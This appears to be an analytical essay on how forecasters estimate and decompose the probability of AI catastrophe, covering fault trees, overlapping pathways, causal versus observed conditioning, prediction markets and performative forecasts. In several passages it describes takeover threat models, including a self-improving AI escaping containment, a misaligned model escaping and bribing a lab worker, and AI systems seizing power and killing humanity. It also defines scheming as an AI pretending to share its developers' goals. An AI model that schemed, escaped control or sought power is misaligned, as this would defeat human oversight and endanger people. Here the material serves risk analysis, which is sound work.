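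### Fault trees

Engineers who assess nuclear plants use fault trees to track causes that combine in different ways. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the method as deductive, because the analyst starts with the failure and works back to its causes. An event tree works forward from an initial fault through the success or failure of each safeguard. Carlsmith's chain resembles a single branch of an event tree.

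In a fault tree, an AND gate means everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one thing below it is enough. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the probability of an AND gate, while an OR gate requires inclusion–exclusion.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of disaster, in which an AI system improves itself until it can overpower humanity. An AND gate joins six conditions:

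- It is possible for AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Somebody builds a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Attempts to contain the AI fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The tree branches below these conditions. Somebody could build a seed AI by inventing a new design, copying a human brain, or using some other method, so these alternatives sit under an OR gate. Copying a brain has its own AND gate because it requires scanning the brain, converting the scan to digital form, and running the result.

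The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter as much as the numbers. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* then not being contained. If each failure had an independent 50 percent chance, the probability that containment fails would be 75 percent under the first version and 25 percent under the second. The second makes more sense, since a superintelligence that stays contained can't overpower anyone.

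In another part of the tree, they were unsure which gate to use because they didn't know whether developers could make an AI's goals safe either before or during its self-improvement, or would have to take measures at both stages. They labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving a probability to each reading. If the measures at each stage had an independent 30 percent chance of failing, the risk would be 9 percent with an AND gate, where both must fail, and 51 percent with an OR gate, where one failure is enough. A forecaster who found the two readings equally plausible would use the average, 30 percent.

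A common cause is easiest to overlook at an AND gate. Suppose a dangerous system is released only if a company's tests and a government's inspection both miss the problem, and each misses it 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1 percent. But a race could both make the company rush its tests and make the government reluctant to delay the release. If the two safeguards always failed together, the chance would be 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues raise a similar concern. Their experts held AI developers and governments most responsible for preventing harm, and competitive pressure gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

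Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in their tree because they thought most of them were too uncertain without much more research. Even with probabilities, the tree would give only the risk from the pathways it covers. It leaves out disasters that don't involve self-improving AI, and it doesn't count humanity's loss of control as a catastrophe unless something worse follows.

### Sorting extinctions by who meant to kill

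Another way to avoid double counting is to design categories that can't overlap. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans. One category covers unintentional killing, as when machines gradually replace farmland with solar panels and people starve. The others cover killing intended by a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself.

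Every such scenario fits at least one of the five categories, but the four intentional ones can overlap because a state and an AI system might both intend to kill. Critch and Tsimerman solve this by putting each scenario into the first category it matches on the list.

That rule makes the probabilities add up, but the order of the list affects how large each category looks. Say that states intended to kill in 30 of 100 such scenarios and AI systems in 40, with both counts including the 10 scenarios where both did. States come first on the list here, so 30 scenarios are counted under states and 30 under AI. If AI came first, all 40 of its scenarios would be counted under AI, and states would drop to 20.

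The rule can also be hard to apply. In the paper's own example of killing by AI, two AI systems seize power, a global war between their human supporters and opponents kills a large part of humanity, and the AI systems later exterminate the survivors. If states fought in that war, a strict reader might classify the scenario under states instead.

The five categories don't cover every existential catastrophe. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and a takeover that killed nobody wouldn't count either. The categories are divided by intent, but the same safeguard can help in several of them. A ban on selling certain DNA sequences might stop a company, a terrorist or an AI system from making the same virus, and each of these cases belongs to a different category.

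### Three meanings of "the risk from misuse"

Even when a forecaster has defined the pathways clearly, "the risk from misuse" can mean three things. It can be the chance that misuse causes a catastrophe before anything else does, the chance that misuse would cause one if every other pathway were blocked, or the amount by which the total risk would fall if only misuse were blocked.

Take someone who thinks loss of control has a 90 percent chance of ending humanity and misuse has an independent 10 percent chance, each considered as if the other didn't exist. The total risk is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91 percent. In 81 of 100 futures only loss of control would end humanity, in 1 only misuse would, and in 9 either would be enough. Suppose misuse comes first in half of those 9.

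| Meaning | Loss of control | Misuse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the catastrophe first | 85.5% | 5.5% | 91% |
| Would cause one if the other were blocked | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Fall in the total if blocked | 81 points | 1 point | 82 points |

Only the first row adds up to the total. The last row is the one to use when deciding which pathway to work on. Preventing all misuse would lower this person's total only from 91 to 90 percent, because loss of control would still happen in nearly all the futures that misuse would have ended. Someone who also put misuse at 10 percent, but loss of control at only 1 percent, would see the total fall from 10.9 to 1 percent. The two people could therefore agree about the risk from misuse and still disagree about how much preventing it would help.

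For small independent risks, the three meanings are nearly the same. With risks of 2 and 1 percent, blocking the smaller one lowers the total by 0.98 percentage points. The meanings differ more for very old patients, because curing one fatal disease may leave a patient to die of another soon afterwards.

The last row also assumes that blocking one pathway has no effect on the other. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a forecaster has to consider alternative routes and shared weaknesses before concluding that blocking one route has lowered the overall risk. Stricter security at AI companies might lower both risks, by stopping terrorists from stealing a model and by making it harder for a misaligned model to escape.

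When a catastrophe requires two causes together, removing either one prevents it, so the reductions in risk from removing each cause can add up to more than the total risk. Epidemiologists see this in diseases with joint causes. *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates* (Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman, 1979) compared lung cancer deaths among American insulation workers and other men. The annual rates per 100,000 were about 11 for men with neither exposure, 58 for asbestos alone, 123 for smoking alone and 602 for both.

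If the men with both exposures had never smoked, their rate would have been about 58 instead of 602, a fall of 90 percent. If they had smoked but never worked with asbestos, it would have been about 123, a fall of 80 percent. The two reductions add up to 170 percent because many of the deaths needed both causes, so removing either one would have prevented them.

AI risks could work the same way. Suppose a takeover has a 10 percent chance and requires both a misaligned system and a race that leads a company to release it too early. Solving alignment would remove the whole 10 percent, and so would ending the race. Researchers working on either problem could correctly say that their work addressed all of the risk, but adding the two figures to get 20 percent would count the same risk twice.

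### How a list of pathways changes people's answers

The probabilities in a list of pathways can add up to too much even if the pathways don't overlap, because people tend to give a possibility more total probability when somebody splits it into parts.

In *Support Theory*, the psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students how likely various causes of death were for a randomly chosen American. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average probability of 58 percent. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22 percent to heart disease, 18 percent to cancer and 33 percent to other natural causes, for a total of 73 percent.

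In Tversky and Koehler's theory, people judge a description of an event by how much support, or evidence, comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description. Splitting A into A₁ and A₂ reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes those cases more vivid, so the parts together have at least as much support as the whole:

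s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose a person gives "AI catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 9, which makes the judged risk 10 percent. If "misuse" and "loss of control" each get a support of 0.8 when named separately, the judged risk rises to 1.6 / 10.6, or 15 percent, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

Something similar may have happened in the poll of AI researchers that Semafor reported. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains that each participant got one of three versions of the extinction question. One covered extinction caused by future AI advances. Another covered only cases where people couldn't control advanced AI, which can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median answer was 10 percent to the narrower question and 5 percent to the broader one. Different people answered the two questions,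 so no one contradicted themselves, and chance may explain part of the gap. But naming a specific mechanism probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

Listing more pathways can therefore raise the total, just as dividing a pathway into more steps can lower it. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the format of the questions may also have raised the answers. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. People who are unsure often divide points more evenly in such tasks, and a fully even split here would put 20 percent on catastrophe for every category. This is a reason not to treat 24 such answers as 24 separate warnings, though it doesn't show that the answers were too high.

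Leaving pathways out causes the opposite mistake. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. With the full diagram, people gave about 8 percent to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those branches 39 percent in total, so the second group should have given "all other problems" about 47 percent, but they gave it only 14. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

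Forecasters know far less about AI catastrophes than mechanics know about cars, so they should expect to have missed more pathways. *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) was one early attempt to allow for this. In 2020, 75 AI safety and governance researchers were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to be the explanation. These included a superintelligent system taking over, a gradual loss of human influence, war and misuse, and respondents could also assign probability to scenarios not on the list. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

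Their answers assumed that a catastrophe happens and gave each scenario's share of the probability. A scenario's overall risk is its share multiplied by p(doom), so someone who gave misuse 20 percent and had a p(doom) of 10 percent would put the risk of a catastrophe from misuse at 2 percent. The shares can sum to 100 percent only if each catastrophe is assigned to only one scenario, which is hard to do when a war might begin with someone misusing AI.

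### Categories that add up

A forecaster can avoid these problems by defining categories so that every catastrophe belongs to exactly one. With only a few pathways, each combination can be its own category. The 130 catastrophes in the first example consist of 50 with loss of control alone, 25 with misuse alone, 20 with war alone, 30 with exactly two of the three, and 5 with all three. This keeps all the information about overlaps, but the number of categories grows quickly with the number of pathways. Three pathways have 7 combinations, five have 31, and the 24 in the MIT study have more than 16 million.

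A longer list of catastrophes is easier to sort by first decisive cause, the earliest event after which nobody could realistically have prevented the outcome. If the AI system that bribed the laboratory worker would have found another way to kill everyone, the decisive cause was its escape. If people could still have shut it down until the worker released the virus, the decisive cause was the release. Forecasters need to write down such a rule before giving numbers, or they may sort the same future differently.

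The third column below shows one possible result for the first example.

| Pathway | Futures in which it plays a part | Futures in which it is the first decisive cause |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 80 | 70 |
| Misuse | 50 | 34 |
| War | 40 | 26 |
| **Sum** | **170** | **130** |

The list also needs an "other" category for catastrophes that involve none of the named pathways. Barrett and Baum put one in several places in their tree, and Christiano gave 15 percent to other irreversible mistakes, almost a third of his total. Since people underestimate what a list leaves out, a forecaster should try to think of missing pathways before choosing a figure for "other". If the forecaster in this example decided that unnamed pathways would cause a catastrophe in another 30 futures, the total risk would be 16 percent.

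## Risk given a policy or a level of capability

A government deciding whether to sign a treaty on AI needs to compare the risk if it signs with the risk if it doesn't. The total risk is only an average of the two, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks the government is to sign.

### What a low total may already count on

Take a forecaster who thinks strict regulation of AI is 90 percent likely. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent with regulation and 20 percent without it. Her total is

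0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.029

or about 3 percent. An opponent of regulation might quote that figure as a reason to leave AI companies alone. But if the quotation persuaded enough legislators, the risk by her own estimates would be 20 percent. A reader made this point in the comments under an article by the writer Richard Hanania. Forecasters may be relaxed about AI because they expect governments to prevent a disaster, so nobody can infer from their low figures that governments needn't bother.

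A second forecaster might accept both of her conditional risks but give regulation only a 10 percent chance. His total is 18.1 percent, about six times hers, entirely because they disagree about whether governments will regulate. A third might put the risk at 2.9 percent with or without regulation. That total matches the first forecaster's, but the policy advice is the opposite, because the third forecaster thinks regulation would not reduce the risk.

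Readers can misread high totals in the same way. The second forecaster thinks regulation would remove nearly all the danger, but readers could take his total of 18.1 percent to mean he has little hope that regulation works.

A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* complains that an unconditional figure makes the risk look like a constant of nature, when it depends on what people do. Yudkowsky demands "action-conditional" figures for the same reason. Some surveys already provide them. The MIT and Queensland study of 24 risks told its experts to assume that companies and governments would take no further measures, so expectations of new laws can't explain any low averages.

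### If somebody built superintelligence soon

In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Raemon argues that people should at least distinguish the overall chance of doom from the chance of doom if somebody builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. Raemon's reason is that how hard superintelligence is to survive and how competently humanity will respond are fairly different questions. Separating the two figures also makes it harder to give a p(doom) that expresses only a general mood about AI.

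One commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques. Much of the disagreement is about whether the techniques available when superintelligence is built will be good enough, so the first figure could greatly overestimate the risk. The commenter also expected people to quote that figure as a prediction of what will happen on the current course.

Numbers show what each side has right. Say that a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance of superintelligence soon, with present techniques, and a 50 percent chance of it later, with better ones. The risk is 50 percent in the first case, 15 percent in the second, and zero if it never arrives. The total is

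0.20 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.175

A journalist who reported the 50 percent as this person's p(doom) would nearly triple the overall figure of 17.5 percent, which is the mistake the commenter expected. But a company that could build superintelligence this year needs to compare the 50 percent with the 15 percent it might face by waiting, and it can't do that from the overall figure alone.

"Present techniques" also needs a definition. It might mean the methods companies use today or those they will have after another year of ordinary safety research, and a forecaster could reasonably give very different figures for the two.

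Another commenter in the same thread thinks constantly about more detailed conditions. One is whether AI systems scheme, that is, pretend to share their developers' goals while pursuing others. Another is whether a leading AI company is responsible and three years ahead of its rivals. People can only discover whether an AI system is scheming, but they choose how cautious a company is and, to some extent, how large its lead is. Conditional probabilities work well for facts that people discover but can badly mislead them about choices.

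### A treaty observed and a treaty imposed

Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, meaning that AI is hard to control, or mild. A treaty would halve the risk of catastrophe in both cases, from 40 to 20 percent in the dangerous world and from 4 to 2 percent in the mild one.

Governments are more likely to agree on a treaty if they have seen something frightening. Say that they sign one in 60 percent of dangerous worlds and 10 percent of mild worlds. Out of 1,000 futures:

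| | Dangerous world | Mild world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures with a treaty | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Catastrophes among them | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| Futures without a treaty | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Catastrophes among them | 80 | 18 | 98 |

Catastrophe occurs in 61 of the 350 futures with a treaty (17.4 percent) and in 98 of the 650 without one (15.1 percent). The rate is higher with a treaty, even though the treaty halves the risk wherever governments sign it.

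This happens because a treaty is more likely in the dangerous world. Before any news, the chance of living in that world is 50 percent. News of a treaty raises it to 300 out of 350, or about 86 percent, and news that there won't be one lowers it to 200 out of 650, or about 31 percent. The difference between those two chances more than cancels the treaty's benefit.

Now suppose that a treaty comes into force for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as a lottery. The dangerous world keeps its 50 percent probability. Statisticians write "do" for a condition that somebody imposes, so with D for doom and T for the treaty:

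P(D | T) = 0.857 × 0.20 + 0.143 × 0.02 = 0.174

P(D | do(T)) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

Imposing "no treaty" in the same way gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 22 percent. A treaty therefore cuts the risk from 22 to 11 percent, which is the comparison a government should use.

The bias can also make the observed figures overstate what signing a treaty achieves. If governments signed only when AI companies were already being careful, the futures with a treaty would be safer partly because of the companies' care.

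A question such as "What is the risk, given a treaty?" is ambiguous. Two people with identical beliefs could answer 17.4 percent and 11 percent, depending on whether they treat the treaty as evidence about AI. To get the second figure, a survey should specify a cause for the treaty that reveals nothing about AI, such as an unexpected election result.

### Can prediction markets guide policy?

People have long argued about the same problem in prediction markets. In a conditional market, people bet on an outcome but get their money back if a stated condition isn't met. It would seem that a government could decide whether to sign a treaty by comparing a market on catastrophe given the treaty with one on catastrophe without it. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a system of government that uses such markets to choose policies.

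The blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, objects that conditional prediction markets estimate what happens when a policy is observed, which can differ from what the policy causes. In Dynomight's example, rising emissions frighten voters into demanding a climate treaty. Emissions could then be more likely to rise with the treaty than without it, even if the treaty has no effect.

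A prediction market that used points instead of money put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat in 2022 at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Its prices implied 5.4 percent if NATO didn't. The obvious explanation for the gap is that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft, and Dynomight thinks this is probably right. But the declaration might also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to take other risks.

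Measuring the outcome after the decision helps only in part. If people bet on a company's share price two years after a decision to fire its chief executive, a fall in that later price can't have caused the firing. But a hidden cause could still have led to both, such as a new owner who hates the chief executive and plans to ruin the company.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a later essay by Dynomight, argues that a government can't avoid the problem by promising to do whatever the market recommends, either. In its example, traders bet on two coins, and the organizer flips whichever has the higher price when the market closes. Contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads, and the organizer refunds all bets on the other. Coin A has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads and a 41 percent chance that it always lands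 tails.

Coin A is the better choice. But if other traders may discover which kind of coin B is, a contract on B is the better purchase. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it, and the contract will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the buyer will get a refund. So traders will pay more for a contract on the coin they think is less likely to land heads.

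Changing the payouts can't fix this as long as the market refunds trades when the price is low. A trader's payout never depends on what would have happened in the refunded cases, so two traders who disagree only about those cases will pay the same price.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices in such examples can be badly biased. He traces the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before somebody makes the decision. To avoid this, he proposes that organizers announce a decision just before making it and let people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can offer "wait" as a third option at each step.

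*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives a case in which market prices favor keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss. Hanson built it as a worst case and thinks the problem is rare. He also suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5 percent of the proposals it would otherwise accept, to show what happens without them. A commenter asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. They probably would, because otherwise the random rejections would be mixed with proposals rejected on their merits.

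Making the decision at random breaks its link to the danger. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on any number but 20, traders get a refund and the decision maker chooses freely. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin flip makes the decision. Traders then bet on what the policy would cause, but the coin flip makes the wrong choice in about one decision in 40.

Economists studying how to reward forecasters have reached a similar result. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that always choosing the option with the best forecast doesn't reliably reward honesty, because forecasts for the other options can't be scored. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the standard remedy of giving every option some chance of being chosen. Larger stakes on the unlikely options can keep the incentives equal. If a policy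 has a one in ten chance of being tried, a bet on it pays or costs ten times as much as it would if the policy were certain to be tried.

Another concern is that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy can profit by getting a worse option chosen, as *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) reports, citing work by Othman and Sandholm.

For an AI treaty, Hanson's conditions would be hard to meet. Negotiations take years, new information about AI arrives constantly during that time, and governments may have secret intelligence about what companies have built. A market that opened just before a ratification vote would be less affected by this. But no government would decide at random whether to sign, and nobody can collect on a bet that everyone dies. Dynomight's second essay advises running more conditional markets but treating the prices like observational statistics,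 which seems right here. A government can then ask why the two prices differ before it acts on them.

Forecasters can sometimes remove the bias by estimating the risk separately for each kind of world. In the dangerous world of the treaty example, the observed risk is 20 percent with a treaty and 40 percent without one, and the difference is exactly the effect of imposing a treaty. This works only if forecasters have identified everything that affects both the treaty and the danger, and it goes wrong if they hold fixed something that the treaty changes, such as the speed of AI progress.

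### Biological risk with and without safeguards

Forecasters have tried conditional questions on a smaller disaster than extinction. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to forecast human-caused epidemics in 2028 that kill more than 100,000 people.

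The experts' median answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute summarizes them, were:

| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

The safeguards on AI models include protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving help it should refuse) and a requirement that companies keep the most advanced models' parameters private. The other safeguard is a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

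These figures are much more useful to a government than the baseline of 0.3 percent. If half of non-experts could make influenza virus, the safeguards would lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. Since each such epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, that reduction would save at least 850 lives a year on average. The calculation is rough, because the difference between two medians needn't equal the median of the experts' own estimates of the difference.

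The experts seem to have treated the safeguards as something governments and companies impose. If they had instead reasoned that safeguards are more likely to become law after a frightening near miss, the 0.4 percent would also reflect the danger that the near miss revealed, and would understate how much the safeguards reduce risk. Future surveys could settle which reading experts use by stating why the law passed.

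The virology result is the other kind of condition, something people learn. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute then tested OpenAI's o3 model with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and found that it had reached that level by April 2025.

Anyone who forecast a baseline risk of 0.3 percent, and a risk of 1.5 percent if AI passed the virology test by early 2026, can't have thought a pass by then was more than 20 percent likely. At 20 percent, that scenario alone would account for the entire baseline, since 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.3. The test result should therefore have surprised these forecasters, and those who still agreed with their conditional forecasts should have raised their overall forecasts about fivefold.

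A later survey by the institute doesn't show a rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists). Their median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was also 0.3 percent, although the definition was slightly broader because it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys may have had different respondents, and some in the second may not have known about o3's result. People may also have decided, once a model had passed the test, that the test mattered less than they had thought. A conditional forecast can miss such a change because it relies on how forecasters expect to interpret future news.

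The second survey concerned a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's abilities in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them had internet access, and one group could also use AI models. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the others to complete them.

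Because the researchers assigned AI access at random, the trial measured the effect of access on success at laboratory tasks. Someone still had to judge what that success meant for epidemics, so Parry and colleagues asked for estimates of the risk given various results from a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The median estimate was 0.7 percent if 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the others succeeded. It was 1.3 percent if half of the participants succeeded and 0.3 percent if only 5 percent did.

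A trial result doesn't cause epidemics, so the observed figure is the right one to use here. A government could use these answers to decide in advance which result would justify new safeguards, then choose among the safeguards by comparing the figures with and without them.

### Finding the questions that would move a forecast

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find the questions that matter most for forecasting extinction from AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three skilled generalist forecasters and asked each for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

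The interviewers then asked for events that would change that probability a lot and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening, in some cases given that an earlier event had happened. The answers form a tree in which each branch ends in a different probability of extinction. For example, an expert might say that the risk depends on whether AI seeks power by 2050 and, if it does, on whether developers manage to shut it down.

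The researchers used these interviews to write 75 questions with definite criteria. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will seriously restrict people's lives, for instance by keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

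The researchers scored each question by its "value of information", which depends on how far a forecaster expects the answer to move the forecast. A simple version of such a score, for an event C and extinction U, is

P(C) × |P(U | C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U | not C) − P(U)|

Suppose a forecaster's probability of extinction is 10 percent. One event has an even chance of happening, and would move the forecast to 14 percent if it happened and 6 percent if it didn't. The expected movement is 4 percentage points. A second event has only a 1 percent chance of happening, but would raise the forecast to 60 percent. If it doesn't happen, the forecast falls to about 9.5 percent. The expected movement is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 1 point. Asking about the second event is less useful, even though it could move the forecast much further, because it almost certainly won't happen.

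McCaslin and colleagues report their scores as a percentage of the maximum possible. The best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.34 percent. The best of ten popular AI questions from existing forecasting sites scored 0.28 percent. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones. However, the popular questions weren't chosen for this purpose, and people may care about their answers for other reasons.

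Even the best question scored far below the maximum, so these forecasters didn't expect any single event to settle the matter. The sample was tiny, and the forecasters answered difficult questions very quickly. The scores measure how much they expected to change their estimates, which may differ from how much they will or should change them. The method was also laborious, since producing the 75 questions took more than 20 interviews.

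The superforecasters cared most about concrete harms, while the experts put more weight on AI's capabilities and on whether developers had managed to align it. The experts were all very worried about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't show whether the difference comes from their training or from their opinions.

A high score doesn't make an event a good target for policy. If AI kept people from voting, that might be strong evidence that governments were handing over too much power. But a law that protected elections would remove this warning sign and might leave the rest of the problem in place.

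### Forecasting one's own choices

Some people find it fatalistic to put a probability on a disaster that humanity could prevent. They worry partly about what listeners will conclude, but there is also a philosophical question about whether a person can have a credence in their own choice.

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that someone deciding what to do can't rationally assign probabilities to the options they are considering. One argument for this view involves betting. Someone who is 70 percent confident that it will rain should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. But a president holding a ticket that pays $1 if she signs a treaty can make it pay by signing. The price she would accept for the ticket depends on what she decides to do, so it doesn't measure a belief about what she will do.

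Alan Hájek defends credences about one's own acts. A bet that gives the president a new reason to sign interferes with the credence it is supposed to measure, but that doesn't prove the president had none. People also seem to have such credences. A smoker deciding whether to quit tonight may think, after five failed attempts, that she probably won't. She may need that estimate to make sensible plans, such as whether to keep cigarettes in the house.

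The treaty example shows how little a decision maker has to settle here. Suppose the president's signature alone would bring the treaty into force, and she has no private information about which world she is in. The risk is 11 percent if she signs and 22 percent if she doesn't. If Hájek is right, she might think herself 30 percent likely to sign, which makes her total

0.30 × 0.11 + 0.70 × 0.22 = 0.187

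If Levi and Spohn are right, she has no total probability of doom while she is deciding whether to sign. Whether or not they are right, she should compare 11 percent with 22 percent, because neither choice carries a risk of 18.7 percent. It would be a mistake for her to refuse to sign because she had predicted that she wouldn't.

An outsider can use the 18.7 percent figure without that difficulty. So can most people who work on AI, because one person is unlikely to change the risk by more than, say, 0.01 percentage points.

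A group can't dismiss its effect on the risk as too small to matter, as an individual might. A thousand people who could each change the risk by 0.01 percentage points could together change it by 10, if their effects added up. A parliament can change the risk by passing a law, even when no single member's vote would make a difference. If its advisers report a total risk of 18.7 percent, that figure includes their guess about how the parliament will vote, and the members may take the guess as given.

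No government controls everything, of course. If a treaty needs two signatures, and a rival will sign with 60 percent probability if the first country does, then signing gives a risk of

0.60 × 0.11 + 0.40 × 0.22 = 0.154

compared with 22 percent for refusing. The first government should forecast its rival's choice and leave its own out of the forecast.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

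A published forecast can affect the event it describes. *Carroll Mechanisms* gives the example of voters who respond to election predictions, and mentions research on such "performative" predictions.

Suppose the risk from AI is 40 percent if a government does nothing and 10 percent if it acts, and the government acts only when the published forecast is above 25 percent. Any forecast above 25 percent would make the government act, so the risk would be 10 percent. With any other forecast, the government would do nothing and the risk would be 40 percent, so no single published figure could be correct.

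If the government responds more gradually, an accurate forecast may exist. Let the chance that it acts be twice the published risk, up to 100 percent. With *r* for the published figure, the actual risk is

0.40 − 0.30 × 2*r*

If the risk is 10 percent when the government acts and 40 percent when it doesn't, and a published forecast of 25 percent gives it an even chance of acting, then the forecast is accurate, because the average of 10 and 40 is 25. But publishing an exaggerated forecast of 40 percent would raise the chance of action to 80 percent and lower the risk to 16 percent. Publishing the accurate forecast would therefore leave the risk higher, which gives the public a reason to distrust both high and low figures from anyone who hopes to influence policy.

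Other forecasts fulfil themselves. If countries join a treaty only when they expect most others to join, a forecast of 90 percent participation and a forecast of 10 percent could each come true if everybody believed it. The forecaster would help choose between the two outcomes and should say so.

In the government example, the forecaster can avoid the conflict by publishing the risk under each option, 40 percent without action and 10 percent with it. These figures remain correct whatever the government decides, as long as the announcement changes only that decision. The announcement might also affect other things, for instance if companies alarmed by the 40 percent figure took precautions of their own.

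If the government acts and no catastrophe follows, people may accuse the forecaster of a false alarm. But the 40 percent estimate applied only if the government did not act, so the outcome cannot show whether it was right.

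## What a change in someone's figure means

A person's p(doom) may rise from 5 to 10 percent because they learned something about AI, answered a different question, heard that a treaty had failed, or were in a low mood. At least six things can change a stated figure, and each has a sign that helps distinguish it from the others.

| What moved the figure | Sign |
|---|---|
| New evidence | The person can name something they didn't expect, and their answers to related questions move too |
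| Time passing | The event and the calendar deadline stay the same, and the fall matches the share of the danger that is now in the past |
| A different event or deadline | The person would still give the old answer to the old question |
| A policy response | The total moves, but the risks with and without the policy don't |
| Deference | The all-things-considered view moves, but the independent impression doesn't |
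| Noise | The figure drifts back when somebody asks again and there has been no news |

A change in someone's figure is justified only if the new evidence is strong enough. A move from 5 to 10 percent takes the odds from 1 to 19 to 1 to 9, a factor of about 2.1, so the evidence should be about twice as likely in futures that end in catastrophe as in futures that don't. A new AI model that performs just as everyone expected can hardly justify that move. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone who revises their p(doom) after every week's AI news is probably overreacting to weak evidence.

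Expectations about policy can change a forecaster's total a lot. If the forecaster who expected strict regulation lowers her estimate of its probability from 90 to 50 percent, her total rises from 2.9 to 10.5 percent, even though she thinks AI is as dangerous as before.

The question behind a person's figure often changes, even before a reporter has altered anything. Paul Christiano put the probability of AI takeover at 22 percent in 2023 and at about an even chance in 2026, but the later figure assumes that people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In September 2026 he also described a change of view without giving a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His total probability may have risen, or it may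 have stayed the same, with more of it now falling in earlier years.

A series of figures from different people can also look like a trend. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Evan Hubinger's "greater than 10%" within a decade, Geoffrey Irving's 50 percent with no deadline, and a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. A reader who saw these in order might think that alarm was growing, even though none of the three had changed their mind.

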